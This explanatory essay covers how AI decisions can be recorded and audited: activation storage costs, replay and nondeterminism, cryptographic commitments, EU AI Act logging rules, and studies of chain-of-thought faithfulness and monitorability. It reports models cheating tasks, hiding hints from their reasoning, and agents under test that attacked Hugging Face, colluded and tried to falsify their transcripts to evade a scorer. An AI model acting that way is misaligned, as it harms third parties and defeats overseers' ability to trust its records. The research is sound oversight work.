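The identifiers of the same 10,000 tokens take 40 kilobytes at four bytes each, about 330,000 times less. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) also counts one vector per layer per token, at two bytes per number, to calculate the storage needed for a simple method of saving a model's state.

The sum leaves out everything the model computes inside a layer. The largest omission is attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a number for every pair of tokens. A text of 10,000 tokens has roughly 50 million pairs, and a model with 64 heads per layer would produce about 512 gigabytes of attention numbers for it, some 40 times the original sum. This amount grows with the square of the text's length. *TokenSeek* (2026) describes the same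 growth in training, where software normally keeps activations until it has calculated how to adjust the weights.

Anyone who has the weights can recompute these missing numbers from the stored vectors. They can also recompute the vectors from the tokens, so a replay record can be much smaller. An activation record is worth the extra storage mainly if the weights may be lost, since it would at least preserve the vectors, or if a rerun may not reproduce the original numbers exactly.

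A developer could save space by keeping only the key-value states. *KV-LTM* (2026), which proposes using these states as long-term memory for personal assistants, puts their size at 131,072 bytes per token for a model with 8 billion weights, or 65.5 megabytes for 500 tokens. Its formula multiplies the number of layers by the number and size of the key-value heads, then doubles the result because each head stores both a key and a value. With eight such heads of 128 numbers each, the states of the 80-layer model would take up about 328 kilobytes per token, a quarter of the original sum. The space needed also depends on whether the states are stored in expanded or compact form. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the expanded states take up almost nine times as much space as the compact ones.

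*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* goes further with a method that stores vectors for only some of the layers and, with other savings, needs 51 to 55 times less space than the simple method. A similar reduction would bring the 13 gigabytes down to about 260 megabytes. But the method is meant to let a model resume work quickly, and it saves space by giving up information about distant parts of the text, which an investigator might need.

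The savings from cruder methods are easy to calculate. Storing each number in one byte instead of two cuts the record by half, to 6.6 gigabytes, but loses some precision. Keeping only every tenth layer cuts the full record to 1.3 gigabytes. If a bank keeps full records for a random 1 per cent of its decisions, the average falls to 130 megabytes per decision. That sample would help researchers study the model's general behaviour, but an applicant who complained would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding her case in it.

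The bank could instead keep only flagged cases, such as refusals that missed approval by a narrow margin. Flagging 1 per cent of decisions would save a similar amount, but the bank would have to flag them before deleting the activations. A flight recorder can overwrite old data because a crash is obvious at once, whereas a refusal based on a wrong debt figure may look routine until the applicant objects.

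### Money, delay and people's time

The table shows what a lender would pay to store records of a million decisions, each with 10,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are written reasoning. The costs are based on a storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month and one version of a model with 70 billion weights.

| Record | One decision | A million decisions | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log with full text | 40 KB | 40 GB | $0.80 |
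| Replay record | 40 KB, plus shared weights | 180 GB | $3.60 |
| Written reasoning alone | 8 KB | 8 GB | $0.16 |
| Activation record | 13 GB | 13 million GB | about $260,000 |

Storage that keeps a model's state ready for immediate use costs much more. *Don't Break the Cache* gives Google's price as $4.50 per million tokens per hour, or about $32 a month for a decision of 10,000 tokens. Archiving the activations of that decision would cost 26 cents a month at the assumed price. Even the archive is expensive compared with running the model again. Processing 10,000 tokens at the GPT-5.2 price costs less than 2 cents, about as much as two days in the archive.

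Saving activations can also slow the system down. If the 80-layer model reads a prompt at 5,000 tokens per second, the computer has to write about 6.6 gigabytes per second to keep up. An event log causes almost no delay, especially if the software writes it after sending the reply, but a crash could then destroy the last entries, which an investigator may need most. TRACE's rule avoids this by making the action wait until its record is written and checked, so the delay depends on how long that takes. The Singapore guidance describes an OpenAI proposal for a ledger of actions that users can inspect afterwards, which avoids the delay of asking them to approve every step.

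Engineers have to build and maintain all of this. Winfield writes in Robohub that each robot needs new code for two parts of his recorder, the list of data fields and the function that fetches the data. He expects the function to vary hugely between robots. The exoskeleton trial adds the task of checking that the recorder works. Its investigators recommended an alarm to tell the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

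Paying people to review a record may cost more than storing it, for every kind of record except activations. The programming agent in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* generated 20.2 million tokens of output, or about 80 megabytes of text. A person would need about 1,000 hours to read it, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Numerical logs are no easier to review. The exoskeleton's recorder was designed to produce 43,200 values an hour. That trial took two investigators one day, but Winfield and colleagues expect a real investigation to need a larger team and weeks or months.

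A lender has less to read if it reviews only disputed decisions. Reading 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes about six minutes, so a thousand complaints would take about 100 hours to read, plus the time staff need to check the text against the other records.

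## The argument that records must be designed in

A lender has to pay for most of these records before it knows whether anyone will dispute a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues build an argument on this problem of timing, and the storage claim comes from it. The argument has four steps:

1. To explain a past decision, somebody needs information about how it came about.
2. People usually produce and keep this information while they decide, even if nobody asks them to.
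3. AI systems keep no such information unless someone has built them to.
4. Designers therefore have to choose, before an AI system makes a decision, whether anyone will be able to explain it later.

A doctor, for example, can still give her reasons when a patient sues. Many medical providers also make doctors write notes on each visit, which takes time, but most people who make decisions have no such duty. Society can therefore wait until someone asks a person for an explanation before weighing its value against its burden. Designers of an AI system have to weigh them in advance. They may have good reasons to store nothing, such as saving space and protecting privacy.

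Designers also don't know which decisions will need explaining. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, people expect an explanation only when a decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, it would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. A lender knows from the start that a refusal affects the applicant, but the reason to suspect an error may appear months later, for example when the applicant learns that a neighbour with the same income and debt got a loan.

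Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare people and machines in a small table:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Can explain a decision afterwards | Reproducible; no social pressure |
| Weaknesses | May be inaccurate and unreliable; feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, an explicit list of terms, and storage |

Two of these entries pose problems for the argument. If people's explanations are often inaccurate, people may not have kept the information that the argument attributes to them. And if an AI system's decisions are reproducible, an investigator may be able to rerun one instead of consulting a record.

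### Accountability without explanations

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, so an explanation requires information about the decision. But they also describe ways to hold a system to account without explaining individual decisions. Under American product liability law, for example, a person injured by a badly designed product can claim compensation no matter how the manufacturer arrived at the design. Statistics can show that a lender approves men more often than women with similar finances. Sometimes a mathematical proof is enough, as when it shows that a lottery follows a fair procedure, even though nobody can explain why a particular number won.

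These methods reduce the number of explanations needed, but they do little for an applicant who wants to know whether the lender refused her by mistake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistics about a system cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision. Proofs work only for tasks that can be specified completely, and predicting who will repay a loan is not one of them. Statistics also require records, since comparing approval rates for men and women requires a list of who applied and who got a loan.

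### What people know about their own reasons

Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that people explain their decisions inaccurately, citing the psychology paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its experiments, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. The four pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and nearly everyone asked about it denied that it had made any difference. A group of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns showed the same preference for the right.

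The people in the stocking survey may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. That explanation is less likely for another of their experiments, in which 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then answered simple questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the real influence, since for some words nobody reported an effect,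 and for others many more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Before giving some people the real hint, Maier showed them a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

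Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to a lending decision. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. A second group never saw the file and guessed how such facts would influence their ratings.

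For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. People who had never seen the file did just as well, at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' were similar. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences people, and that the readers were not remembering how they had decided.

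This conclusion remains disputed. Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking experiment to discredit introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson do not claim that people can never report their reasons accurately. They accept that people know privately what they paid attention to and intended, and that the influences in their experiments were often only one of several causes.

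Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to explain their decisions fairly accurately when they have been taught explicit rules, and give clinicians as an example. The doctor in court is therefore a favourable case for the 2017 argument. She has learned which symptoms point to which illness, so the reasons she gives may well be right. But a colleague with the same training and patient notes could probably give the same reasons, which suggests that they come more from medical rules and the notes than from a memory of the diagnosis. Nisbett and Wilson also predict that explanations become more stereotyped over time, because people forget some influences and invent others, and a court case may begin years after the diagnosis.

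So people keep some information about their decisions, but less than the argument assumes, and they cannot easily tell which parts are accurate. This weakens the argument's contrast between people and machines, but not its claims about machines. It also suggests that hospitals are right to require notes, since human decisions may need records designed in advance too.

### Recomputing a decision instead of storing it

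The step about AI systems faces a different objection. Running a trained model is a calculation, so anyone with the same model and input can repeat it, as with the loan network. Language models involve random choices, but a computer normally generates these from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of choices. An investigator with the input, model version, settings and seed should therefore be able to recompute all the activations, even though the system deleted them.

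If replay works, the system can keep a few kilobytes instead of gigabytes and still allow a full investigation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by advising designers to store data from each decision so that people can reconstruct and test it later. Replay would therefore reduce how much designers have to store, but they would still have to store something. The size of the reduction depends on whether the second run matches the first.

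### Why two runs can differ

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes a test that removed all deliberate randomness. The laboratory sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the software always picked the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

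The differences come from rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100, get 100.4 and round this to 100. Adding another 0.4 would leave the total at 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding this to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals also depend on the order of addition.

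Thinking Machines found that when a language model answers requests, this order changes with the number of requests the server processes together, not with the unpredictable finishing times of parallel processors, which engineers often blame. The server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

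Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new code was slower, though the company had made little effort to optimise it. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models.

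Even with this fix, a different type of processor or a new software version may change the result. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how outputs diverge across hardware, software and numerical precision. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits to save memory but doing all calculations in 32 bits to reduce rounding errors.

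A bank cannot wait for a complaint before it installs software that gives the same answer every time. If the original run used ordinary software, the new software's answer may differ from the one the applicant received. To repeat the original run exactly with the old software, the bank would need to know how the server had batched her request with those of other customers. The bank therefore has to plan for exact replay before it makes the decision.

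Many investigations do not need to reproduce the original computation exactly. The answers about Feynman diverged because, once one token differed, the model was continuing a different text. Investigators can prevent this by feeding the saved tokens of the original answer back through the model instead of generating new ones. Only small rounding differences in the activations should then remain. These could still reverse a decision if "approve" and "refuse" were almost equally probable, but investigators could at least see from the replay that the decision was nearly a tie.

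### Changed models and changed data

Updating the model can change the result more than rounding does. Suppose the bank retrains the loan network after refusing the first applicant, and B's weight in the final score changes from −2 to −1.5. Her income of 0.6 and debt of 0.5 still give activations of 0.7 and 0.4, but the score becomes 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the retrained network would approve her.

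An investigator who didn't know about the update might conclude that the log was false or that an employee had overruled the program. She would also give the applicant the wrong advice, because the applicant's debt had to be below 0.48 under the old weights, but the limit under the new ones is 0.525 (0.875 times income). She can find the rule that was in force only if someone kept the old weights and recorded which version handled the case. If the bank rents a language model, the provider may have retired that version.

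Replay can also go wrong when a system draws on outside data. If the applicant's true debt was 0.4, the credit agency may have corrected its figure before the investigation starts. A replay that contacts the agency again will use 0.4, give a score of 0.4 and approve the loan. The investigator may then look for a fault in the bank's software, even though the error came from the agency's old figure. She needs the agency's original reply, which cannot be recomputed if nobody saved it.

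The replay objection therefore succeeds for activations but not for the materials of the replay, which someone still has to save.

### Factors that nobody measured

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a harder case, which a perfect replay would not solve. In a lawsuit, the parties often identify the important factors only after the event. Suppose the refused applicant claims that the bank's model disadvantages older people. The model has no input for age, so an investigator cannot change her age and run the case again. The model could still disadvantage older applicants if they tend to have lower incomes or higher debts. To find out, the investigator would need the ages of many applicants, which the bank never asked for.

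Replay reproduces the original calculation and a complete activation record stores it, but age was not part of that calculation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say people have an advantage here because someone can ask them to refine their explanations afterwards. A loan officer can answer a question about age that nobody anticipated, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give little reason to trust his answer.

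After the event, the parties can still agree, perhaps through a third party, on another measure to stand in for age. Engineers can sometimes train a model to estimate the missing factor, which is easier if the designers planned for such updates. Courts can also assume the worst about a party that should have had the information, or hold it liable for unreasonably poor records. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues prefer that companies measure protected characteristics from the start. They want the law to allow this and to forbid using the data for anything except checking that the system is designed correctly. The bank would then need to collect information that its model doesn't use, so a record of what the model did would not be enough.

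### How to prove that nobody changed a record

A bank that keeps its own records could alter them after a complaint, and the checksum in the robot recorder's draft standard would not reveal the change. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes stronger tools, including *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the bank hands over on the day of the decision and opens only if there is a dispute.

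To make one, the bank puts the record and a long random number k through a hash function H, which turns any data into a short string:

c = H(record, k)

The bank sends c to a regulator or publishes it, and keeps the record and k private. If the applicant complains, the bank reveals both to the investigator, who recomputes the string and compares it with c. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a different record that gives the same string, so if the bank has changed the debt from 0.5 to 0.7 to make the refusal look better, the strings won't match.

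The random number k protects the applicant's privacy. If the bank records income and debt to two decimal places, there are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible combinations. Without k, anyone who saw the string could quickly try them all and find her figures.

The bank can commit to its weights in the same way. An investigator would then know whether B's output weight was −2 or −1.5 on the day of the refusal, and the bank could not swap versions to make a replay come out in its favor. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes audit logs that combine commitments with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The bank could use such a proof to show that its committed weights and the applicant's committed figures give a score below zero, while keeping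 both secret.

Kroll and colleagues want these tools to establish *procedural regularity*, which means that the decision-maker announced rules and applied them consistently in every case. They point out that publishing a rule doesn't achieve this, because a person can still wonder whether the decision-maker followed it in her case. They also argue that tools used during design are far more powerful than those added to a finished system. For example, a commitment made after a complaint can't prove what the record was before the complaint.

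A commitment also cannot show that the record was true when the bank made it. If the software recorded the wrong debt, the commitment preserves the wrong figure. A rule can also be applied consistently and still be a bad rule, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017) replies to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. In the case about age, commitments could prove that the bank applied the same formula to every application, but the formula might still disadvantage older people.

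### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial unplanned changes to the system. They must also help the provider to monitor the system after sale and the organisation using it to monitor its operation. Designers have to build in this capability before the system makes any decisions, as the 2017 argument recommends.

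Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026), a blog post, gives the minimum period under both articles as six months. This would help a borrower who complains after three months, but the logs might already be deleted if the borrower complains after seven.

Article 12 sets out minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These entries record events and don't describe how the system compared two faces. Article 12 doesn't mention activations or written reasoning. The minimum also doesn't guarantee that an investigator could rerun a case in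 which the system failed to recognise someone, because it covers only inputs that led to a match.

For credit scoring, Article 12 contains no such list. It requires traceability of the system's functioning to a degree appropriate to its purpose. For a lending agent, this arguably includes the reasoning text, but the article doesn't expressly require that text, nor does it expressly require everything needed for a replay. Retraining a model may not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned the change in its original assessment of the system. Technical standards still in preparation may settle some of these questions. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

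None of these logging duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI systems built into products subject to EU safety law will now start on 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report, these dates apply to both providers and deployers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the law clarifies a grace period for certain systems already on the market.

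The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but they allow the European Commission to limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products where other safety laws give at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

The Omnibus also partly addresses the problem of unmeasured factors. It allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but the data may be gone by the time an applicant sues.

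### The storage claim and the readability claim

The storage claim is too strong if it means that a system never keeps enough records unless it is designed to. A provider's abuse logs may happen to contain the whole application and answer, and if the model is still available, an investigator may need nothing more. But a borrower cannot count on this, because the provider did not choose what to log or when to delete it with her complaint in mind. For anyone who must be able to investigate any decision, the storage claim holds for inputs, outside data, generated tokens and the model version, but it holds for activations only if the investigation requires the exact original numbers.

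Records can be "designed in" long after the developer built the model, as long as someone arranges to store them before the decision. A bank, for example, can record applications with the software around its model, without retraining the model. A log added today would cover only later decisions.

The 2017 argument gives the readability claim less support. Training a system on terms listed in advance makes its decisions easier to explain, and Kroll and colleagues add that choosing an uninterpretable system when an interpretable one was available is itself a design decision. Neither point establishes that people can never understand a record from a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to train a substitute for a missing term after the event. If the bank has saved the materials needed to replay a decision, researchers can re-examine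 it years later with better methods, but those methods can't recover a debt figure that nobody saved.

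## Written reasoning as a record of the decision

Written reasoning seems to count against the readability claim. Developers had models write out intermediate steps because this improved their answers, and a page or more of plain language about each decision was a by-product. If this text accurately describes how the model decided, a readable record can exist without anyone having designed one, and the lender only has to store it.

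### A record that nobody planned

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why reasoning models produce their written reasoning and why people can read it. Developers train these models to write at length before they answer. In its simplest form, this training rewards a correct final answer, regardless of what the model wrote before it.

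The structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, limits what a model can compute in one pass. Within it, numbers move only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose the 80-layer model works out an applicant's total debt in layer 60. Later tokens can use that result through the key-value states, but only from layer 61 upwards. To start a new calculation from the total, the model has to write it as a token, which enters at the bottom layer. Any long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

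This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models don't, because these models first learn from human writing and keep using words much as people do. Their *externalized reasoning property* combines two claims, that a transformer must use the text as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks and that people can understand the text by default. Developers chose both the architecture and the human training text for other purposes, and a different architecture could remove the property.

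Ignoring the written reasoning during training also leaves it under less pressure to look harmless. Developers reward polite, harmless-looking replies, so a reply may not show that the model is doing something wrong. In their reasoning, models that cheat on a task often write phrases such as "Let's hack" before doing so.

### Faithful, monitorable and plausible text

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. It is *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can use it to determine properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model is breaking a rule. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it a convincing argument for the answer. An investigator can judge plausibility by reading the text, but she needs evidence from outside the text to judge faithfulness.

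Suppose the applicant's file contains a note from the branch manager, "I would turn this one down". The lending agent writes that a debt of 0.5 is too high for an income of 0.6, and refuses the loan. If it would have approved the same application without the note, its written reasoning is plausible but unfaithful.

Text can also be faithful but hard to monitor. If an agent writes only "debt too high, refuse", debt may really have decided the matter, but an observer can't tell whether the agent checked the figure. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* therefore treats monitorability as a combination of faithfulness and verbosity. Conversely, if an agent writes that it is skipping an income check because the applicant is an existing customer, the bank can see that the agent skipped the check, even if the stated reason isn't the real one.

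Monitorable text need not be plausible either. "The check will fail, so I'll enter an invented figure" is a terrible argument for a decision, but a supervisor can learn from it that the figure was invented and why. A polished memo that included the figure without comment would be more plausible but much less monitorable.

Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation without testing it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built written reasoning into their models or datasets also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more careful in its *Issue Brief* (2026), which says the text is often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning but is not guaranteed to reflect the internal computation perfectly.

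### Tasks that require written steps

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The model may *need* to write out its reasoning to complete a task, or it may merely *tend* to do so on tasks it could complete without writing.

Comparing one debt with four-fifths of one income probably requires no written steps. The model may reach a refusal while it reads the application and then write several paragraphs that have no effect on the outcome. To reconstruct a borrower's debts from three years of bank statements, however, the model has to carry subtotals from one stage to the next. If it can't do this within a single pass, the subtotals must appear in the text in some form.

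Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring useful but not robust when it relies only on a model's tendency to write out its reasoning. Even when a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write down only some of its reasoning. The agent with the bank statements has to write its subtotals, but it doesn't have to write that the applicant's postcode changed its decision. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

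### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning omits a factor that changed its answer by adding the factor themselves and comparing the answers with and without it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this before reasoning models became common. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the study used sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. In some, the answers to the example questions followed a pattern of position, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. The result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking survey, in which position affected people's choices but nobody gave it as a reason.

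Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such studies measure faithfulness as a fraction:

faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint where the reasoning acknowledges it / all answers changed by the hint

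The acknowledgement rate covers only the questions on which a model switches to the hinted answer. If it switches on 20 questions out of 100 and acknowledges the hint on 5 of those 20, the rate is 25 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a rate of about 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an investigator shouldn't take length as a sign of completeness.

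Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

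The definition of acknowledgement makes a large difference. In Young's main method, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
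|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the texts that the professor's opinion affected apparently mentioned it, but only about half made clear that the answer depended on it. So an investigator who finds the manager's note in an agent's reasoning should still ask whether and how it affected the decision.

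Young's test may also make some models look worse than they are. Young ran each question once without a hint and assumed that the hint caused any later switch to the hinted answer. Some models would have switched by chance, and in those cases it was correct for the reasoning to omit the hint.

In a simple keyword count by Young, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so a lender that used this model and saved only its replies would lose every such reference.

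*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports an even lower figure, with models acknowledging hints in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. This is a share of all trials, so it isn't directly comparable with Chen's results. When researchers asked afterwards, the models confirmed in 99.4 per cent of cases that they had noticed the hint. But if the original question was still part of the text they were reading, they could have found the hint there when asked, and their confirmation would reveal little about how they had reached the first answer.

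Newer models may make the method less useful. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 followed such hints much less often than its predecessors, which made the existing tests less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this statement. Later results partly support the post. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found that all eleven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, still followed simple hints more often than chance.

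### Hints that are too easy

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, objects to a common reading of these experiments. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need, and suggests treating the written reasoning as a scratchpad. A clerk uses a scratchpad for sums she can't do in her head, and nobody expects it to list everything that influenced her. A model can follow a hint that "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it is unsurprising that the written reasoning omits the hint.

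METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue.

Emmons and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated it more widely. A simple hint gives a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while a complex hint gives a rule that leads to the wrong answer. A toy version of a complex hint might be to multiply 17 by 23, divide the product by 4, and count forward from option A by the remainder. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the hint points to D.

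Dhoot and colleagues gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without help, so that it had less reason to fall back on the hint. They then measured how often it followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint:

excess = share of questions where it silently followed the hint − share where it chose that answer anyway

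With simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always disclosed doing so.

This supports METR's reply, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether a model was unable to work out a complex hint silently or became less inclined to follow the hint once it had worked it out in writing. They also didn't instruct the models to hide anything, and they tested only whether the models wrote down their working, not whether a monitor could understand it.

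Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy with written reasoning to their accuracy when they had to answer at once. For hints based on multiplying long numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. If a lender switches from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, a calculation that used to require written steps might no longer have to appear in the text. The investigator therefore has to test the model version that made the decision.

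Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they did not need to. For every combination of model and type of complex hint, the model followed the hint without mentioning it in at most 30 per cent of cases. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out reasoning a habit, and warn that further training could undo it.

Saved versions of the OLMo-3 model from different stages of its training give some idea of how such habits form. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After a later stage of training on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it tended to write a derivation that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own work. A reader would probably find the later text more convincing,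 although it is less faithful. The result comes from one family of models, and Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that it holds for others.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning.

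The reasoning helped explain actions that would have been puzzling in a bare event log. For example, many agents spent much effort looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such scorer, so an investigator who knew only the real test procedure might never have guessed the motive.

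METR had an AI system label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could get more than one label. The system labeled 97 agents as citing an interest in the scorer, 89 an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 an assignment from another agent, and 21 an interest in helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

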